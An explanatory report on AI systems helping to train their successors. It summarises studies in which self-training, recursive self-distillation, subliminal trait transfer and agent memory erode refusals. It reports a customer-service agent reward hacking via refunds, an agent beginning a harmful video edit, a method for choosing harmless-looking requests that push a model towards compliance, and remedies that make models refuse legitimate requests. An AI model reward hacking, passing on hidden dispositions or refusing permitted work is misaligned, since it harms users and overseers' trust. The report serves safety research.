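# Human checkpoints and independent evaluation in self-improving AI training pipelines

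## How an AI system takes part in its own training

In a self-improving training pipeline, existing AI models do part of the work of building their successors. They write training software, generate some of the training data, run experiments and grade the results, while people direct the process and approve some of its steps. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion", but no system at the time could attempt this. Large language models made such attempts possible, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes parts of this process as everyday engineering.

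Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses the term more narrowly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. No current system can do this. The essay also describes the main worry about RSI, which is that the unintended behaviour today's models occasionally show could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. How seriously to take this worry depends on which parts of the process a model controls and where a person can still stop it.

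### One training round

A training round is one pass through the loop, which turns the current model into a changed model that starts the next pass. Developers overlap the stages and repeat some, but they usually follow the order below.

A round starts with choosing a goal, such as a weakness to fix or a research idea to try, and how much computing to use on it. People still make most of these choices. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the output of OpenAI's coding agents, according to the company's September report *Research acceleration* (2026). (An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, acting and observing the result until it reaches a stopping point.) It is less clear who comes up with the ideas. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind the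 model GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's agent Codex had helped to generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

To test how well Claude models judge the next step in research, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answer from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and the answer from the best model of April 2026 in 64%. This selection favours the models, because the researcher had made a mistake in every case. Anthropic reports that on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

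Language models first learned almost entirely from text that people had written, but developers now add large amounts of material that models write, such as worked solutions, practice problems and grades for other answers. Self-training means training a model on data, feedback or tasks that it or another model produced. In self-play, a form of self-training, a model sets problems and then tries to solve them, and some versions need no starting material beyond the model itself. People typically choose the training method and inspect only samples of the data, because models can write more than anyone can read.

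The training run then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Pretraining, the long first part, teaches the model to predict text. Post-training shapes it into something useful. Agents write much of the code for both and repair it when it breaks. In one case Anthropic describes, tens of thousands of training jobs began to fail after a routine upgrade. The engineer in charge gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting after another, traced the failures to a debugging flag and had a working fix in about two hours. The job would normally take two to three days.

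Agents can also carry out a small post-training job from start to finish. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) tracks their scores on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which an agent must improve the performance of an open-weight model. The best score in March 2026 was 23.2%. By August, Locus, a system running on Claude Opus 5, had reached 44.7%. With more compute, Locus produced models that together outperformed the official, human-made instruction-tuned release of Qwen3-1.7B. That is a very small model, and training a frontier model is far more complex. People at the large developers still decide which runs to scale up and which to pause.

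Alignment training, a part of post-training that is especially important for safety, aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, for instance by following instructions, declining harmful requests and reporting honestly on its own actions. A developer usually shows the model examples of good answers first. People, or another model, then grade the model's own answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make higher-graded answers more likely. This produces a disposition rather than a written rule that an engineer could look up and check. The disposition is stored in the same weights that the next round of training will change.

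After the run, the developer evaluates the new model by testing it under set conditions. An evaluation consists of a set of tasks or situations, a procedure for putting the model through them, and a rule for converting its behaviour into a result. Some evaluations measure capability, for example whether a model's bug fix passes a software project's own tests. Others measure safety, for example the share of harmful test requests that a model declines (the refusal rate). A result holds for the situations tested, and how far it extends to others has to be established separately.

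AI systems now do much of the scoring. Chen and colleagues use "evaluator" for any mechanism that produces a signal of a candidate's quality, including proof checkers, test suites, human raters and language models that act as judges. They reserve "verifier" for mechanisms whose approval comes with a guarantee, such as formal proof checkers. A language model that grades answers gives no such guarantee. People choose the tests, write the grading instructions and read the results, though often only in summary.

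Promotion is the decision to replace the current model in the pipeline with the new one. In a research prototype, a script can make this decision by keeping whichever version scores highest. OpenAI says that its people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Smaller approvals come up often between promotions. The Rundown AI reports that Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline at Anthropic, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

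Engineers use "checkpoint" to mean a copy of a model's weights that the training software saves at intervals so that a run can resume after a crash. In discussions of oversight, the word means a point where a process must stop for inspection. Below, "checkpoint" has only the second meaning, and a stored copy of the weights is called a "saved model". A human checkpoint is a point where the pipeline cannot continue until a named person approves, which saving a model does not require.

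Once a model is promoted, the company starts using it internally, often before customers have access. Anthropic, for example, lists separate dates for internal access to its Claude Mythos Preview model and for the model's release. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. These agents write code and run experiments for the next model, so a new model can begin to shape its successor before anyone outside the company has used it.

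In the last stage, release, the developer gives customers access to the model or publishes its weights. People make this decision too, and it attracts the most outside attention. The loop can continue without release, because a developer could hold a model back indefinitely and still use it to build the next one.

### Self-training, automated research and the closed loop

Writers use "self-improvement" for at least three arrangements that differ a great deal in what they demand of people.

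A developer may train a model on its own outputs. The model solves problems, a checker keeps the correct solutions, and the model trains on those. People can run this process once, look at the result and stop. It is recursive only if the gain also makes the system better at producing further gains, which is the criterion Wen (2026) uses in a separate survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. Repeating an optimisation many times does not by itself meet that criterion.

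Agents may also do research for a developer. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they recovered of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours of work, for about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Agents doing this kind of research are not necessarily improving themselves, and their findings help the next model only if someone decides to use them.

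In a fully closed loop, the system generates a change, validates it and applies it with no human review. Small research systems have done this for narrow purposes. Wen concludes that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. Wen also concludes that the studies do not show unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

People often cite evidence about one of these arrangements in arguments about another. A company can have agents write nearly all of its code and still require a person to approve each model before it is promoted. A much less capable system can run without human oversight, using a script that promotes the highest-scoring model.

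### What a loop can improve, and how closed it can be

Chen and colleagues distinguish such cases by what the system improves and by who validates the improvement. They collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them this way, using four categories for what the system improves. Another 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

| What the loop improves | What happens | Papers |
|---|---|---|
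| Behaviour in deployment | The system revises its answers, adapts its weights to the query at hand, or edits the prompts, tools and memory around the model | 393 |
| Trained policy | The model generates data, rewards or teaching signals that update its own weights in a training phase | 340 |
| Evaluator | The system strengthens or changes the judges, tests and rubrics that define "better" | 318 |
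| Research process | The system proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and discovers algorithms | 139 |

"Policy" here means a model's learned way of choosing what to do. The categories differ in how long a change lasts. A revised answer lasts only until the task ends, edits to an agent's tools and memory can accumulate indefinitely, and a change to the policy stays in the weights.

Loop closure is the degree to which a round runs without a human decision. The survey divides it into three levels. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite or a reward model drives the improvement, while people audit outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, no person reviews anything. Nearly all the papers belong to the middle level, which is broad enough to include both an engineer who studies every result for a day and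 one who approves a summary in ten seconds.

Chen and colleagues call it bounded self-refinement when a system improves against a fixed evaluator that it cannot alter. An observer can then at least say what the system is converging on. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that also rewrite the standard for what counts as better, and so have no fixed external anchor. They consider a closed loop that modifies its own evaluator the most consequential combination, and few papers study it.

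The counts describe the field only roughly, because the papers are a sample, one person checked the classification, and about 54 of the 379 papers added in a second search were off topic. A bigger limitation is that the most advanced work happens inside the leading companies, and the survey can include only the part they publish.

### How much of the work AI now does

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how AI systems take part in their own training. Both companies took the measurements themselves, and in several cases used their own models to do the grading.

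As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That figure counts lines merged to production, while the 90% or more that company leaders have cited also includes scripts and experimental code. Neither number translates directly into faster research. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* gives one reason: AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value, which raises the share but adds little to real output. Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

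The company's newer index is meant to measure research as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% six months earlier. On a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, an AI system leads when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

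IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index behind the 26% figure. Staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level of automation. A systematic bias in how Claude rates its own contribution would therefore bias the 26% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some outside evidence that the work has sped up, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, found most informative.

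*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's November report, estimates that, without human intervention, agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed over the same months, so researchers may partly have learned what to delegate. That also makes the 46% hard to compare with Anthropic's 26%, which is a share of all the work, not a success rate. OpenAI also found that in the six months before its September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

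Agents' success rates vary widely around the averages. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Watching a training run is also one of the jobs that used to keep a person close to the process while the weights were changing, so people could easily stop looking at the stage where agents are most reliable.

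## How safeguards weaken over successive training rounds

A training run can finish without a technical fault and still produce a model that refuses fewer harmful requests than its predecessor. If the run rewards only better mathematics or code, it changes the weights but does nothing to preserve the model's tendency to refuse. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on data chosen by people could weaken its safety training, even when the instructions were harmless. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to models that generate their own training data. In that setting, each weakened model can become the starting point for the next round.

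### Training for capability alone

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) has the clearest curves of refusal rates during training. Liu and colleagues took three small instruction-tuned models that refused nearly every harmful request and trained each with two self-training algorithms. With EVOL-RL, the model answers the same problem several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Absolute Zero is a form of self-play that uses no outside data and rewards the model both for setting tasks and for solving them. Neither algorithm rewards safety. Each run lasted 500 steps, or weight updates. Liu and colleagues tracked the refusal rate on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set kept out of training.

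All six runs followed much the same course. The models began with refusal rates of 96–99%, lost 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps, and levelled off at about 70–75%. These are the figures for EVOL-RL:

| Model | Refusal rate at the start | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.04% | 69.85% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.65% | 75.38% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.22% | 72.13% |

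Capability scores rose over the same steps. The Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests rose from about 1% to 30%, while the measure its training optimised showed only improvement.

Liu and colleagues also report a run with a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, that ended at 69.85%, the same figure as for the Qwen model. No whole number of refusals out of 520 gives that percentage. It could be an average over several runs or a copying error, so the Gemma result deserves less weight than the others.

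Assuming a constant rate of loss per round can underestimate the early losses in curves like these. If a model's refusal rate falls from 98% to 73% over 500 steps, and every 100 steps count as one round, a constant rate means the model keeps (73/98)^(1/5), or about 0.943, of its remaining refusals each round, a loss of about 5.7%. After two rounds, at step 200, its refusal rate should then be 98% × 0.943², or about 87%. But the measured fall by that point was 15 to 20 points, which would leave this model at 78–83%.

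If the model stood at 80% after 200 steps, it lost almost 10% of its refusals in each of the first two rounds and about 3% in each of the other three. A developer who assumed the average rate throughout would therefore underestimate the loss in the first few hundred steps. They would also overestimate the loss over the next few thousand. At that constant rate, the model would refuse only about 5% of the requests after 5,000 steps, but Gemma-2-2B-IT still refused 61% after a run of that length.

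The rounds in this example are segments of one continuous run, with no model promotion or change of objective at step 100. In a real pipeline, the data and the objective change between rounds, and each change might cause another steep fall. The refusals that survive the first round might instead be harder to train away, and we can't tell which from a single run.

Looking inside the models partly explains why refusal is so easy to damage. Liu and colleagues identified a set of internal features, patterns of activity that a separate tool can isolate, that contribute to refusing and make up between 1.2% and 1.8% of all features. Switching these off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while rescaling a random set of the same size moved the rate by at most about 8 points, with no trend. Holding the same features close to their original values during training kept refusal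 above 95%, which suggests that their drift accounts for much of the loss of refusal.

### Whether bad data explains the loss

A model that writes its own training material might eventually write something harmful and learn from it. Shao and colleagues tested this on four Qwen2.5-based models that other researchers had trained with Absolute Zero. The four were a general and a coding version at each of two sizes, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

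After self-training, every model was less safe on every safety benchmark tested. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. These models had started at only 64–71%, so their scores had less room to fall than those of the models Liu and colleagues used. The fall was much steeper on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for malicious software. The two coding models had refused almost a third of those requests before self-training, but afterwards they refused only 0.6% and 5.0%. Meanwhile, the smaller coding model's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 54.0% to 72.6%.

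To find the cause, Shao and colleagues took the smaller coding model, whose safe rate on HarmBench had fallen from 70.5% to 63.5%, and read the problems and solutions it had produced during self-play. These were ordinary coding exercises with no explicitly harmful content. They then fine-tuned the original model to imitate all the correct solutions from self-play, instead of training it with reinforcement learning. Its safe rate fell to 52.25%, a loss of 18 points compared with 7 under reinforcement learning.

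The same kind of harmless data therefore did far more damage under one training method than under the other, and Shao and colleagues suggest that optimisation pressure may be a main cause. The difference in damage is convincing, but the explanation is harder to judge from one model and one benchmark, because imitation and reinforcement learning differ in more than pressure. Reinforcement learning works on answers the current model already gives, whereas imitation trains the model to reproduce fixed texts, many of them written by later versions of it. Shao and colleagues call the ablation preliminary.

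A self-training model can also set its own curriculum. SEAgent, a 7-billion-parameter agent that operates a computer, uses its recent failures to choose similar tasks of increasing difficulty to practise. On 140 cases from a safety benchmark for such agents, its rate of completing unsafe tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after self-training. When asked to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, it had refused before self-training, but afterwards it opened the editing software and started work.

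Some of that rise may reflect greater competence, since the agent's success rate in one code editor also tripled. But Shao and colleagues separately measured how often the agent intended to act unsafely, and this also rose in most categories. Results for individual categories are less reliable because the 140 cases are split among ten categories. Unsafe completions rose from 18% to 71% on phishing websites but fell from 44% to 13% on captchas, the puzzles that keep bots out.

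### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Finding nothing harmful in training data is weaker evidence that the data is safe than it appears. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from data with no visible connection to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure and repeat it on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell the teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard every output that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

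The trait seems to pass from teacher to student mostly through a single direction in the teacher's internal activity, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). When the researchers removed that direction while the teacher was writing its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the direction to a model that had received no instruction, the student still acquired the trait.

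In a self-improving pipeline, an unwanted disposition in one model could therefore reach its successor through data that both an automatic filter and a human reader would pass. This transfer would not create the disposition, because the first model must already have it. The severity of the risk depends on the conditions, and research on this is unsettled.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appears when they train with LoRA, a method that uses less compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The effect is strongest when that addition is of intermediate size, and it disappears when training adjusts all the weights. The effect also depends on context. In one series, the untrained Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that loved wolves, the share reached 50.4%,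 but only with the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) as in training. With no system prompt, it was 12.9%.

The signal also depends on exact details of the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. The same paper argues that the teacher and student must start from identical initial weights. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which appeared two months later, found transfer between models that differed in initial weights, pretraining data, size and architecture.

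Another way round this condition is to select data instead of generating it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers by how strongly a trait would favour them. Training on the top-scoring pairs strengthened the trait in four models unrelated to the scoring model.

In a self-improvement loop, the dispute over common origins hardly matters, because the student is usually a later version of the teacher. It matters more whether the effect survives when training changes all the weights, as pretraining does. If Nief and colleagues are right, the effect would be weak in that case. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but they trained these through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose.

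A developer who tests for this would also need to check for traits other than the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 such tests on open models, the trait that gained the most was not the teacher's. The traits were colours, animals and cities. If harmful dispositions behave the same way, a model could pass a test for its teacher's flaw and still have inherited a related one.

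### How benign feedback can produce misalignment

Text is a narrow channel because it gives the student only the words the teacher produced. Distillation can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) describes as a richer channel for hidden traits. In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher receives a request with extra context, such as a hint or a user's comment, while the student receives only the request. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, so the model learns to answer as if the context were there.

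The loss for one answer is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. Each token contributes KL(teacher ‖ student), which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree. In recursive self-distillation, the updated student immediately becomes the next teacher, so every update is a small training round.

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) ran this procedure on two open models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B. They trained on 20 harmful requests, and neither model initially gave a harmful answer to any of them. The extra context was either the word "Excellent" or the sentence "I like Owls". Neither cue made the untrained models more compliant when added to a request.

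After recursive training with "Excellent", Qwen3 answered 97% of the 440 unsafe questions in SORRY-Bench, up from 31%. Phi-4 rose from 26% to 94%. Qwen3 took six passes through the 20 requests (120 updates), and Phi-4 took four (80 updates). Scores for mathematics and for following instructions did not fall, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer an explanation that runs as follows:

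1. The model refuses a harmful request. With "Excellent" added it refuses too, but the probabilities of its first few words shift slightly.
2. Training moves the model's behaviour without the cue towards those shifted probabilities.
3. The changed model becomes the teacher. The cue shifts its probabilities again, from the new starting point, and training absorbs that shift as well.
4. Safety training mostly affects the opening words of an answer. Once the accumulated shift makes some other opening likely, a compliant answer tends to follow.
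5. From then on, the model is learning from its own compliant answers.

Refusals can weaken much more when the teacher changes with every update than when it stays fixed. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time (odds of 99 to 1) and the cue lowers those odds by 5%. If the original model remains the teacher, training can lower the odds to about 94 to 1, and the model still refuses 98.9% of the time. If the teacher changes with every update, the odds fall by 5% each time. After 100 updates they are about 0.6 to 1, and the model refuses 37% of the time.

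The experiments fit this account, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. Compliance did not rise when they froze the teacher at the original model, or when they used ordinary fine-tuning to train the models on their own initial safe answers. The trained model differed from the original mainly in the first few tokens of its answers, and the difference grew with every pass. The cue "Do not help with my request", which makes words of refusal more likely, caused no erosion.

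This is a small version of the compounding that Anthropic worries about in its essay. In the curves from Liu and colleagues, safeguards weaken more slowly as training continues. Here the weakening compounds until the model refuses almost nothing, and with further training its answers become repetitive nonsense.

For a more realistic setting, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had another model play the user, as either an enthusiastic learner or a practical-minded reader. They told it to accept refusals and never ask for an exception. In one version, the simulated user commented after each answer, and its first comments praised the refusals. Compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55%. In the other version, the user stated a preference for clear or practical explanations before the answer, and compliance reached 64%. The simulated user in the first version could only praise, so it also praised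 the model's answers once the model began to comply. Its feedback was benign in that it applied no pressure, but it did not distinguish good answers from bad ones, as a reviewer who objected to the first harmful answer would have.

Harmless training requests can also cause misalignment if they are selected for their effect on the weights. Randomly chosen harmless requests caused none, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote an algorithm that picks out those that shift the weights towards compliance. Training only on these raised compliance to between 53% and 83%. A developer is unlikely to assemble such a set by accident, because the algorithm needs an already misaligned model to guide it. But a saboteur could assemble one, and nobody would notice by reading the requests.

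Across six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, compliance rose more in larger models. The smallest model became slightly less compliant, while the largest gained 64 points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this is because bigger models respond more strongly to their context, which gives self-distillation more to amplify.

These figures are the highest misalignment the researchers found in each setting, counting only passes where the answers were still coherent. They also trained towards a meaningless cue rather than a useful skill, and they leave open whether the same thing happens when a developer uses self-distillation to make a model better at, say, coding.

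### Experience in an agent's memory

An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights. Many agents keep notes on past tasks and consult them during similar ones. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect such notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that four of the agents carried out before and after they had notes to consult.

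| Model | Harmful browser tasks | Harmful household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% → 23% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 25.3% → 28.6% |

The rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. Longer prompts alone can disturb a model, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. In a version where agents kept adding notes as they worked, GPT-4o's rate on browser tasks went from 37% to 51% with the notes but only to 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the notes caused the increase.

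The researchers then read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the notes described how to complete a task, and almost nothing in them was about when to stop. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless. Adding notes about refused tasks largely prevented the rise in unsafe responses, but it also made the agents refuse more legitimate requests.

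Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through 50 software problems for three rounds and summarised its strategies after each. With those summaries in its context, its refusal rate for requests to write malicious software fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The rate of successful attacks rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so more than half of the requests it no longer refused did not lead to a successful attack. Changes to how an agent organises its work can have a similar effect. A system that spent 20 iterations optimising its own coding workflow ended up writing three solutions and combining them. Its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step tended to select the most detailed malicious program.

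The timing can also differ greatly from that in weight training. In a simulated customer-service job of 100 rounds, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B behaved steadily until sometime between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, a case of reward hacking, and its rate of unsafe actions jumped. Widely spaced tests would have shown a safe agent and then an unsafe one, with no warning in between.

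Safeguards that erode through an agent's memory are easier to restore than those that erode in its weights, because a developer can delete the notes. In 40 hand-written cases where past ratings favoured a bad action, no model behaved unsafely once Shao and colleagues had removed the memory. But developers can train new models on records of what their agents did. If those records show agents carrying out tasks they should have refused, the new models could learn the habit in their weights.

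### How far the results extend to frontier models

All the experiments above that changed a model's weights through self-training used open models, most of them small. The largest was Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters, which became less safe after training on model-generated planning tasks. The behavior of the Qwen3 models under self-distillation gives little reason to expect that size alone would preserve a model's safeguards.

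The evidence on closed models covers memory and fine-tuning through a developer's service. Notes from harmless work made GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet less safe, but both are well behind the current frontier, and newer models may resist better. In one run of the 40 cases just mentioned, with the misleading ratings in memory, the automatic judge found that GPT-5 acted unsafely in 14 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. GPT-5 made no mistakes in the sales and financial cases but failed 8 of the 10 customer service cases.

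These experiments differ from practice mainly in leaving out the alignment training that developers normally do next, which may restore refusals lost in an earlier stage. Shao and colleagues tried a small repair on one of their 7-billion-parameter models, using 1,000 examples of safe and unsafe answers. The model's safe rate on HarmBench had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%, and the repair raised it to 62.75%. They regard this as insufficient, but it recovered about 70% of the loss with very little data. The experiment does not show whether such a repair restores the original disposition or only the behaviour that the benchmark tests.

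Training a model on its own outputs can even make it safer if safety is the training objective. In *SIGMA*, Gatys and Cheng (2026) had a model generate moral dilemmas and grade its own answers against a written specification. Its harmfulness score fell from 22.6 to 14.8 on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and from 79.1 to 3.8 on a test of whether agents turn against the people they work for. This fits with the other results, since safeguards erode when the objective ignores them, and self-generated data does not make that inevitable.

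Refusal rates measure only how a model responds to openly harmful requests, most of them a sentence or two long. A model could refuse all of these and still misreport its own work or tamper with a test, and those failures would matter more in an agent that helps build its successor. A drop in refusals can also overstate the danger, as with the coding agent that often failed to complete the attacks it no longer refused. Most of the experiments measured refusal or compliance because it is easy to count, so they provide little evidence about whether honesty erodes at the same speed.

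None of these studies followed a frontier model through its developer's own training rounds. That would require results from the same safety tests before and after each stage, including the capability training that comes before the final alignment training. Testing only the finished model cannot show how much safety the earlier stages removed or how much the final stage restored.

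## How safeguards can be kept from one round to the next

A developer can protect a safeguard before, during, or after the capability training that would weaken it. Beforehand, the developer can include safety data in pretraining. During capability training, the developer can limit which parts of the network change or keep replaying old safety examples. Afterwards, the developer can run new safety training or return to an earlier saved model. A pipeline can combine several of these methods.

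### Anchoring the circuits that carry refusal

Liu and colleagues linked refusing to a small set of features, which they call a circuit, and they base their remedy on it. Their method penalises changes in the circuit's activity and lets training alter the rest of the network freely.

To find the circuit, they use transcoders, small extra networks that re-express a layer's activity as a large number of features, few of them active at once. Each feature gets a score, which is its activity multiplied by the rate at which the log-probability of a refusal changes with that activity. Liu and colleagues scored features on 1,429 harmful prompts from three datasets and took the intersection of the results, so that the circuit would not depend on one style of wording. Training then maximises

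J(θ) − λ · Σ KL(original activity ‖ current activity)

Here θ is the weights, J(θ) is the ordinary self-training objective, the sum runs over the features in the circuit, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The original activity comes from the aligned model at the start of the run and stays fixed.

| Run | Refusal rate without anchor | With anchor | Capability score without anchor | With anchor |
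|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, 500 steps | 69.85% | 98.47% | 64.72% | 64.58% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT, 5,000 steps | 61.24% | 95.81% | 45.82% | 45.37% |

The first refusal rate is the doubtful figure mentioned earlier, but the second run shows the same pattern. Liu and colleagues also tried a more conventional remedy, a reward model that penalises unsafe answers. It slowed the loss of refusals but reduced the gains in capability.

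Anchoring can lead a model to refuse harmless requests from ordinary users. The Llama model refused only about 90% of harmful requests at λ = 0.5, so Liu and colleagues chose 0.8 to get above 95%. They report that the model then refused fewer than 18% of 1,000 harmless requests, which could still mean about one in six. Elsewhere the paper gives λ as 0.1, so it is unclear which setting produced the main results.

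Liu and colleagues prove that if the penalty stays below ε, the average probability of refusal changes by at most C√ε. Halving that bound therefore requires cutting the penalty to a quarter. They give no value for the constant C, and the proof assumes that the circuit governs refusal.

That assumption may hold less well over time. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted refusal circuits by learning which neurons a model could do without. On their own, circuits with less than 1% of the parameters refused every harmful request in a test set. But separate extractions from the same model shared only 26% of their components on average. Across 20 saved models from Llama-3-8B's safety training, the overlap between circuits in consecutive models fell from 98% to 78%.

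Liu and colleagues compute their circuit once, citing earlier evidence that circuits largely survive fine-tuning. The SafeEvo results suggest that after enough rounds, keeping the old features stable might no longer preserve refusal. They don't refute the earlier evidence, because they concern neurons instead of transcoder features, and safety training instead of capability training. A developer could extract the circuit again, but the new reference would then be a model whose safeguards may already have weakened.

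### Treating the loss as forgetting

Continual learning is the study of how to train a network on one task after another without losing the earlier ones. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety as the first task and later fine-tuning as the second. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 mathematics problems using six different methods. In a harder version, they replaced 10% of the problems with harmful questions and answers. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully.

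| Method | How it protects earlier training | Benign data | 10% poisoned data | Mathematics score (benign data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 76.7% | 24.8% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | Penalises changes to the weights most important for safety | 44.8% | – | 23.8% |
| MagMax | Merges the two stages afterwards, keeping the larger change to each weight | 16.0% | – | 22.8% |
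| Learning without Forgetting | Keeps internal activity on the new data close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that would raise the loss on stored safety examples | 0.9% | 16.6% | 22.6% |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | Trains the model to reproduce the safe model's output scores on stored examples | 0.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% |
| Refresh Learning | Replays stored examples, with a brief unlearning step before each update | 0.2% | – | 22.0% |

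On benign data, the three methods that store safety examples did best. They need few examples. DER used 250, and with only 50 its attack success rate on poisoned data rose from 2.3% to 3.5%. DER adds a term λ‖f(x) − z‖² to the training loss, where f(x) is the current model's output scores for a stored request and z is the safe model's scores before fine-tuning.

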